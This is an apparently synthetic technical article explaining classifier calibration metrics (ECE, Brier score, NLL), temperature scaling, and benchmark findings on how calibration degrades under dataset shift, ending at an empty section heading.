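# Calibration of softmax confidence under dataset shift

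## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed set of classes. Neural-network classifiers usually also output a probability for each class, and users tend to read the largest one as the chance that the answer is right. Important decisions can depend on that reading. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstruction-detection network has low confidence, and automated diagnosis, where low-confidence cases should go to a human doctor.

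Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a classifier assigns to events and the frequencies with which those events occur. It depends on the data as well as the classifier, so a network that is calibrated on data like its training data often becomes miscalibrated when the inputs change, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted to data from before the change.

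### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classification network gives each of the $K$ classes a raw score, the logit $z_k$. A function named the softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer, $\hat y$, is the class with the largest $p_k$, and its confidence is that largest value, $c = \max_k p_k$. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Doubling every logit raises the confidence to 0.87 but doesn't change the answer. The formula guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to 1, so finding out whether 0.67 or 0.87 is closer to the share of correct answers requires measurement.

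### Calibration of the top class and of the whole vector

Top-label calibration concerns the answer alone. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence:

$$\Pr(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

A classifier whose average confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose average confidence falls short of its accuracy is underconfident.

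A stricter definition requires all $K$ probabilities to be correct together. Among the inputs for which the network outputs the vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$, class $k$ must occur with frequency $p_k$, for every class and every vector. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists joint, full, canonical and strong calibration as names for this property.

The definitions coincide with two classes but can differ with three. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a classifier that outputs six different probability vectors equally often, each with 0.6 as its largest entry. The top class is right 50%, 60% or 70% of the time depending on the vector, and the average is 60%, so top-label calibration holds. But when the output is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the true frequencies are 0.7, 0 and 0.3. The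 difference matters when a decision depends on the less likely classes. For example, two outputs may both assign 0.9 to an empty road, with the remaining 0.1 on a person in one case and on an animal in the other. A top-label measure does not distinguish between them, although a car perhaps should respond to them differently. Most work on neural networks nonetheless measures only top-label calibration, which is usually what "calibrated" means without a qualifier.

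### The signed gap and the expected calibration error

The simplest measure is the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy over $n$ examples:

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A positive gap means overconfidence. The measure's weakness is that overconfidence on some predictions can offset underconfidence on others.

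The expected calibration error (ECE) removes some of that cancellation. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Take ten predictions, six with confidence 0.9 and four with confidence 0.6:

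| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The classifier is overconfident in the upper bin, which contributes 0.14 to the ECE, and underconfident in the lower bin, which contributes 0.06. ECE adds the two contributions, giving 0.20. The signed gap subtracts them, giving +0.08, which is the difference between the average confidence of 0.78 and the accuracy of 0.70. ECE alone therefore does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the true calibration error of a two-class model splits exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part, and they give a way to estimate each.

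A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. Points below it mark overconfidence, because accuracy there is lower than confidence. (The survey by Wang (2023), *Calibration in Deep Learning*, has the two sides the wrong way round.)

### The Brier score, log-likelihood, and why a low ECE proves little

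Two older measures score the probabilities directly, without bins. The Brier score is the squared error between the probability vector and the true label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

Some papers leave out the division by $K$, which makes their scores $K$ times larger. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability of the true class:

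$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score. Most classifiers are trained to minimise NLL, which penalises confident errors without limit. The loss is 6.9 when the true class has probability 0.001, against 0.69 when it has probability 0.5. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the drawback of NLL as its sensitivity to very small probabilities, and that of the Brier score as its insensitivity to the probabilities of rare events.

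The Brier score splits into three parts: reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The split is easiest to follow if each of the ten predictions above becomes a forecast of the event "this answer is right", with $a_i = 1$ if it was and 0 if it was not. When all predictions in a bin share the same confidence,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

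Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the confidences separate answers that are likely to be right from answers that are not, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. For the ten predictions, the score is 0.042 − 0.002 + 0.210 = 0.25, with the terms in the same order. The resolution is close to zero, and the little separation there is goes in the wrong direction, because answers with confidence 0.6 were right more often than those with 0.9. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 would lower the score to 0.21 and the ECE to zero.

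ECE measures only the reliability part, so a low value is weak evidence that a classifier is good. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set of half dogs and half cats. It is calibrated but useless, with an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.69. A classifier that is right on 95% of the images, always with confidence 0.9, has a worse ECE of 0.05 but a better Brier score of 0.05 and a better NLL of 0.22. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that predicting the class frequencies within each group of inputs gives a calibrated classifier, however the inputs are grouped. The groupings range from one group per input, which gives the ideal classifier, to a single group, which gives a constant prediction. Even the constant prediction is calibrated only in-distribution, that is, on data from the distribution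 that supplied the frequencies. If the share of dogs rises to 80%, the prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.3.

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) get worse when a task becomes harder, even if confidence falls by the same amount as accuracy, so a rise in either under shift does not prove miscalibration. A careful comparison therefore needs both accuracy and a calibration measure.

### How bins and sample size distort ECE

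The ECE of a finite test set estimates the true calibration error, which compares each exact confidence value with the accuracy at that value. The estimate has two biases, one upward and one downward.

Binning lowers the ECE because errors inside a bin cancel. Putting all ten predictions from the table into one bin reduces it from 0.20 to 0.08. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error can never exceed the true error, and that for any fixed set of bins, some data distribution makes a badly miscalibrated model look perfectly calibrated. In their experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, the measured error of a recalibrated network was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

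Small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a bin holds 25 perfectly calibrated predictions, each with confidence 0.8. The observed share of correct answers will still miss 0.8 by about 0.06 on average, and because ECE takes absolute values, misses above and below add up instead of canceling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences and found that ECE on 200 examples was consistently well above zero. The bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks, so it is worst for well-calibrated models.

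More bins reduce the first bias and worsen the second. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the sample size. The bound on the remaining bias then shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times the data. Accurate networks put most of their predictions near confidence 1, so the lower bins are almost empty when all bins have equal width. Roelofs and colleagues found consistently less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

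These errors are large enough to change conclusions. Roelofs and colleagues used each estimator to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. Using the common 15-bin ECE led to the same choice as using their best reconstruction of the true error for three classifiers. Using their own estimator, which adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from one bin to the next, did so for seven. They also calculated that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 examples, and that with fewer than 500, only an error above 10% can be detected reliably. Those figures are for a root-mean-square version of the error, so they apply only roughly to ECE.

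The upward bias in estimated ECE also depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for models that are right more than half the time, lower accuracy generally means more bias. In one family of image networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. Shift usually lowers accuracy, so part of a measured rise in ECE can come from the estimator, especially when the test set is small.

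Newer estimators reduce the problem but don't remove it. Berta and colleagues fit a correction to the probabilities on part of the test data, then measure how much it improves a suitable score on the rest. The result is, on average, a lower bound on the true error. They tested the method on predictions from real classifiers of tabular data, redrawing the labels so that the true error was known. In the two-class tasks, most estimators that use the same points for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for variants of the new one. However, the new estimator tends to underestimate the error. With three or more classes, it typically recovered about 72% of the absolute error over the whole probability vector.

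### Kinds of shift and the test sets that recur

A model is trained and calibrated on data from a source distribution $P_S(x,y)$ and used on data from a target distribution $P_T(x,y)$. Dataset shift is any difference between the two distributions. Ovadia and colleagues give the example of online services whose data change with the time of day, the season and popular trends.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the label probabilities for a given input stay the same, so $P_S(x) \neq P_T(x)$ while $P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x)$. This can break calibration. Suppose a classifier assigns confidence 0.8 to some daylight photographs, of which it gets 90% right, and to some night photographs, of which it gets 60% right. With two daylight photographs for every night one, its accuracy at confidence 0.8 is exactly 80%. If the camera moves to a site where it works only at night,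 the label probabilities for each photograph stay the same, but accuracy at confidence 0.8 falls to 60%, making the classifier overconfident by 0.2.

Label shift is the reverse: class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so $P_S(y) \neq P_T(y)$ while $P_S(x \mid y) = P_T(x \mid y)$. For example, an epidemic might raise the share of infected patients from 2% to 10% without changing the symptoms. If a model was calibrated before the epidemic, Bayes' rule implies that patients to whom it gives a 0.2 probability of infection now have a probability of about 0.58.

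Real shifts often mix these types, and researchers mostly study them using a few shared test sets. ImageNet-C applies synthetic corruptions such as blur, pixelation and compression artefacts to ImageNet pictures, each at five severities from 1 (mild) to 5 (heavy). CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. ImageNet-V2 consists of 10,000 new photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural images, also from 200 classes, selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, classifies them poorly, so low accuracy is by design. WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data or wildlife photographs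 from new camera locations.

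## How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling uses a single number to raise or lower all of a network's confidences together. This can correct much of the miscalibration in many image networks of the 2010s because they shared the same problem. Their logits were too large, and their training caused much of this.

### Why training inflates the logits

Suppose a network trained with NLL (cross-entropy) already classifies every training example correctly. Its loss is still above zero because its confidences are below 1, and multiplying every logit by a number above 1 lowers the loss. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class true, the NLL is 0.41. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.14, and tripling them lowers it to 0.05. The predicted classes stay the same, but the loss keeps falling towards zero, so training keeps scaling up the logits.

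On new data some answers are wrong, and larger logits increase the loss on those answers. If the second class is the true one, doubling the same logits raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. When all errors are of this kind, doubling lowers the average loss only if more than about 74% of the answers are right. A network that has memorised its training set gets every answer there right, so doubling lowers its training loss whatever its accuracy on new data.

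Guo and colleagues saw this in 2017 when they trained a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Late in training, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse, as measured by NLL on the test images. They also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim that these choices caused the miscalibration.

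Later experiments fit the same explanation. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained a small vision transformer, a network without convolutions, on the same 10,000 synthetic images. Early on, its test error was above 20%, but its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images. By the end, the training ECE was almost zero and the test ECE had risen close to the test error. This is expected if every confidence is near 1, because the gap between confidence and accuracy then nearly equals the error rate. When the network saw fresh images throughout training, its test ECE stayed low. Carrell and colleagues present the link between calibration and memorisation as a regularity with exceptions, and overconfidence is not universal. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the newest image models, especially those without convolutions,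 were among the best calibrated.

### Fitting the temperature

The procedure leaves the network itself alone:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Take labelled examples from the source distribution that the network did not train on. These form the calibration set. The validation set that developers use to choose training settings can serve.
3. Run the network once on each example and store the logits.
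4. Find the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on those examples:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_{ik}/T}}$$

5. Divide the logits of every new input by $\hat T$ before applying the softmax.

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. At $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. As $T$ grows, all $K$ probabilities approach $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches 0, the confidence approaches 1. Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted before a shift often fails to calibrate confidence after it.

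The search for $T$ is very fast, taking about ten steps of a standard optimiser in the 2017 experiments. Some implementations write $T = e^{\tau}$ and search over $\tau$ to keep $T$ positive without a separate constraint (*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, 2026). The method also works for a model that outputs only probabilities. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by $T$ gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used a multiplier of this kind to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated.

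### The condition at the optimum

The minimum is easier to find with $\beta = 1/T$, since the loss on one example is then $-\beta z_{y} + \log \sum_k e^{\beta z_k}$. The derivative of the second term with respect to $\beta$ is $\sum_k p_k z_k$, where $p_k$ are the scaled probabilities. It is the average logit that one would expect for the true class if those probabilities were right. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

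$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

At the best temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities. If the expected average is larger, the probabilities are too concentrated on the classes with high logits, and $T$ has to rise.

Suppose every calibration example has logits of 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and the true class has the highest logit in 60% of cases, the middle one in 30% and the lowest in 10%. The average true-class logit is 1.5. The expected logit is 1.58 at $T = 1$ and 1.5 at $T = 1.20$, so minimising NLL gives $T = 1.20$. The confidence is then 0.62, slightly above the accuracy of 0.60 even on the data used for fitting. NLL depends on how the errors are distributed over the other classes as well as on the number of errors, so minimising it does not necessarily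 make average confidence equal accuracy. With two classes, the condition makes confidence minus correctness average to zero only when each example is weighted by the difference between its two logits. An alternative is to choose $T$ so that average confidence equals accuracy, which gives $T = 1.28$ here. Clarté and colleagues proposed that rule in 2023, and Mattei and Loureiro describe it as competitive with the usual one.

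Multiplying both sides of the condition by $\beta$ gives the equivalent condition that the scaled network's average NLL on the calibration set equals its average entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. This entropy is the NLL one would expect if the scaled probabilities were the true ones.

The second derivative of the loss with respect to $1/T$ is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities. It can't be negative, so the loss is convex and any local minimum is global. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the network makes no errors on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, just as it did during training. With a small calibration set this can happen by luck, and scaling then makes the network more overconfident. Requiring $T \ge 1$ prevents that.

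### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling and five alternatives on 19 combinations of network and dataset. The table shows some of their results, with ECE as a percentage, computed using 15 bins. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function that maps old probabilities to new ones. Matrix scaling replaces $z/T$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a full $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ a vector.

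| Data | Network | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 (an older, small design) | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.35 | 13.24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.77 | did not converge |
| Birds, 200 species | ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 5.22 | 21.13 |
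| 20 News (articles) | 3-layer averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 5.52 | 9.10 |
| Reuters (articles) | 3-layer averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

The large improvements in ECE are too big to be an artefact of binning. NLL, which is computed without bins, also fell, from 1.50 to 1.04 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. The smaller differences are less reliable. Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling outperformed all the other methods on images, but in their results it had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image networks and none of the four text networks. For four of the other five image networks, the best method beat temperature scaling by less than 0.3 percentage points, which is probably too small a difference to measure reliably with 15 bins.

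Matrix scaling did badly because it has too many parameters. It has 10,100 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the calibration set held 5,000 images. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it was close to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially one-dimensional.

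A single temperature still helps some current models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them substantially overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on held-out items.

However, a single temperature can only raise all confidences or lower them all. The ten predictions used earlier to illustrate ECE were overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and no value of $T$ corrects both. A temperature above 1 also lowers confidences that were justified. *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, 2018) reported that on CIFAR-10 temperature scaling left 40% of predictions at 99.6% confidence, while a network trained with an added calibration penalty made 72% of its predictions at 99.7% confidence.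 Having fewer high-confidence predictions matters when a user must check every answer except the most confident ones.

### Two kinds of ranking

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of the classes within each input, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order. The class with the largest logit is still the prediction, so accuracy stays the same. In the 2017 experiments, temperature scaling never changed the test error, whereas histogram binning (replacing each probability with the observed frequency in its bin) raised the error of one ImageNet network from 23% to 48%.

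The ranking of different inputs by confidence is another matter. With three or more classes, temperature can change it. Take input A with logits (1, 0, −20) and input B with logits (2, 0, 0):

| Temperature | Confidence on A | Confidence on B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.731 | 0.787 | B |
| $T = 2$ | 0.622 | 0.576 | A |

B's top class has a larger lead than A's, but it competes with two other classes. A's top class effectively competes with only one, because a logit of −20 gives A's third class almost no probability. Raising the temperature shrinks the leads, so the number of competing classes matters more. A's confidence overtakes B's at $T = 1.44$.

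With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how inputs rank by confidence. The confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-m/T})$, where $m$ is the larger logit minus the smaller, so at any temperature the input with the larger $m$ has the higher confidence. *Safety-Flag* states without qualification that scaling leaves the ranking of items unchanged, which is correct for a moderator that chooses between two labels.

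The ranking of inputs matters when a system handles its most confident cases alone and passes the rest to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) acknowledges that temperature can re-rank inputs but finds the benefit small. On CIFAR-100, scaling lowered the ECE of three networks but hardly changed how well their confidences separated right answers from wrong ones. The temperature that minimises NLL need not be the best for ranking, and *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) instead tunes $T$ directly on a ranking measure. Re-ranking can also help when the output is a set of plausible classes rather than a single answer. In the experiments in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), calibrated probabilities gave smaller sets, which would be impossible if scaling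 preserved the order of probabilities across inputs.

### Other post-hoc maps

The main alternatives let the correction vary with the confidence or the class. Isotonic regression can raise some confidences and lower others, but a higher input never gets a lower output. Its steps create ties, and fitting a separate function for each class can change the predicted class. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) describes a version that pools the data from all classes into one strictly rising function, which preserves accuracy. Spline calibration replaces the steps with a smooth curve. Ensemble temperature scaling, which needs only one network despite its name, takes a weighted average of the scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform $1/K$ for every class, and fits the weights along with $T$.

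Guo and colleagues found that simple corrections beat flexible ones. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to overfitting in *CalArena*, a much larger comparison that tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 model-dataset pairs and ranked them by Brier score over the whole probability vector. Plain matrix scaling again barely improved on a single temperature. But structured matrix scaling, which has as many parameters and adds penalties suited to the number of classes and examples, ranked first among the multiclass methods. On multiclass image tasks, it won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods. Splines ranked fourth overall. Binning methods often made the Brier score worse than no calibration, even though they scored well on ECE.

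These rankings are for all $K$ probabilities and could differ for the top class alone. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) still describes temperature scaling as a consistently strong and preferred method on top-label ECE. Mattei and Loureiro prove that among all corrections of the form $Wz + b$, only temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so a more flexible method that guarantees the same accuracy must be nonlinear.

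### When people disagree about the label

Even when the inputs don't change, a fitted temperature is only as informative as the labels used to fit it. Suppose 60 of 100 people give a photograph one label and 40 give it another. A dataset that stores only the majority vote records the first label, and a network that predicts that label with confidence 1 is right by that standard. A confidence of 0.6 would better describe what people think.

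Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared two ways of fitting the temperature on datasets that keep individual annotators' votes. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 votes for each sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature in the usual way, by NLL on single labels, and another by Brier score on the distribution of votes. The second temperature was higher in all nine tests and gave a better Brier score against the votes on held-out items. The score, not divided by $K$, improved by 0.002 to 0.003 on the images and 0.045 to 0.134 on the sentence pairs. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern.

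The large figures for language overstate the effect of disagreement. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous items, and the second temperature had an advantage because it was fitted on half of them. The usual temperature left an ECE of 0.09 to 0.24 on these items. This suggests that they were harder than the examples used to fit it, and that part of the gap therefore came from a change in the data. The two temperatures also minimised different losses. The image comparison has less of this problem, and its gap was small.

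Majority voting, rather than temperature scaling, discards the information about annotator disagreement. If each calibration example were labeled by one randomly chosen annotator, the usual procedure would fit the temperature to the distribution of votes, because the expected NLL over such labels equals the NLL against the whole distribution.

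## What the benchmark studies measured as shift grew

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on new examples from the same distribution as the calibration set. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested it and six other ways of getting probabilities from a network on examples that differed from that set by increasing amounts. Later benchmarks have largely kept the 2019 design of fitting every method on source data and then measuring calibration on shifted test sets.

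### The 2019 benchmark

Two of the seven methods, the plain softmax and temperature scaling, make one prediction per input with one network. The other five average several predictions. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. Dropout runs one network many times and switches off a random part of it on each run. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for the weights and draws new weights for each run. Two variants apply dropout or SVI only to the last layer, which takes less computation.

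| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet | Rotated or displaced digits |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 corruptions at five severities |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | The same corruptions |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts) | LSTM, a recurrent network | Posts on ten topics absent from training |
| Criteo (online advertisements) | Three hidden layers | Random replacement of categorical values |

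Ovadia and colleagues trained each method on unshifted data. Except on ImageNet, they also tuned each method's settings for the best likelihood on held-out unshifted examples. They used no information about the shift before the test. They applied each of the 16 corruptions at five severities, which gave 80 corrupted copies of each image test set.

### Results on corrupted photographs

A network that loses accuracy stays calibrated only if its confidence falls by as much. Confidence did not fall far enough on the corrupted photographs. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruptions became more severe, whichever method produced the probabilities. The table shows the ECE of four methods over all the corrupted test sets. A quarter of those sets had an ECE at least as high as the 75th-percentile figure.

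| Method | CIFAR-10, 25th percentile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, 25th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

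Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted before the shift, gave lower ECE than no scaling at every quartile on both datasets. But it removed a smaller share of the error where the error was large. On CIFAR-10, scaling reduced ECE by 61% at the median and 38% at the 75th percentile. On ImageNet, the reductions were 29% and 21%. These comparisons are rough because the two methods may reach the same percentile on different corruptions.

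The ensemble's advantage also depended on the amount of shift. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was slightly higher than that of temperature scaling at the 25th percentile, but at the 75th percentile it was 0.110, compared with 0.180 for temperature scaling. A developer who compared the two methods only on clean or mildly corrupted images would have had little reason to use ten networks.

Temperature scaling lowered the median NLL on CIFAR-10 from 1.12 to 0.87, but on ImageNet only from 2.91 to 2.84. (The published CIFAR-10 table swaps the 25th and 75th percentiles of NLL, which doesn't affect the median.) On ImageNet, dropout had a lower ECE than temperature scaling, so its confidences matched its accuracy better. But its probabilities as a whole were worse, with a median Brier score (not divided by $K$) of 0.754, compared with 0.726 for temperature scaling and 0.733 for the plain network.

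The methods ranked differently on MNIST. SVI was the least accurate method on unshifted digits but had by far the best Brier score under heavy shift. On CIFAR-10, its median ECE was 0.064, worse than temperature scaling's, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. Results on MNIST's small, simple images were therefore a poor guide to results on the larger datasets.

### Advertisements and text

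Temperature scaling made calibration worse on the Criteo data, where the task is to predict whether a user will click on an advertisement from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one with a set probability, which they raised to increase the shift. This roughly imitates a live service in which old categories disappear and new ones arrive.

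| Method | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.373 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 |

Temperature scaling made ECE and the Brier score worse throughout the table and raised the median NLL from 0.79 to 0.83. A fitted temperature below 1 would have this effect on a network that becomes overconfident under shift. The ensemble had the best Brier score but no advantage in ECE, so its lead on photographs only partly carried over to this task.

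For the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues compared the entropy of the predictions instead of ECE, because the network had learned ten topics and the shifted posts came from ten others, so none of its possible answers was correct. Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise entropy on the new topics, and only the ensemble was consistently less certain about them. A similar test mixed DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or more.

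### Why natural shifts were a necessary test

Corrupting the photographs in a dataset leaves their scenes, labels and class frequencies unchanged. Moving to a new hospital can change the scanner, the patients and the rate of disease all at once. Yet Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that for years most studies of calibration under shift used only the corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet. Other researchers had already found that conclusions from synthetic shifts do not always hold for realistic ones.

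Roschewitz and colleagues therefore chose eight tasks in which the source and target images come from different places, devices or populations, or are different kinds of picture:

| Task | Classes | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Photographs of animals | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Entity30 | 30 | Photographs of animals and objects | Other subtypes of the same classes |
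| iCam | 182 | Wildlife photographs | New camera locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |
| CXR | 2 | Chest X-rays from CheXpert | Chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, another hospital's collection |
| RETINA | 5 | Eye images from one collection | Two collections from other countries |
| EMBED | 4 | Mammograms from one scanner | Other scanners, and a second image type from the first |
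| CameLyon | 2 | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

The study covered 420 trained models. Training started from random weights for 240 of them, one for each combination of six architectures, eight tasks and five training losses. The other 180 started from foundation models, using four pretrained encoders for each ordinary task and five for each medical one. The losses were standard cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, a combination of those last two, and focal loss. All except standard cross-entropy are meant to discourage overconfidence.

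Roschewitz and colleagues count ten post-hoc methods. These include temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a hybrid of the two, each with and without unrelated outlier data in the calibration set. They also include an energy-based method that gives each input its own temperature, and a correction that can be added to any of the others. The researchers used the same training-loss strengths on every task and chose them by in-distribution calibration, because a developer can't tune a loss on target data that doesn't exist yet.

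The energy-based method had achieved the best published results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on the natural shifts, temperature scaling did at least as well when both methods used the same outlier images.

Natural shifts do not come in graded severities, so researchers can use the eight tasks to compare methods on realistic data, but not to trace how ECE rises as one particular shift grows. Synthetic corruptions are still useful for that.

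### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

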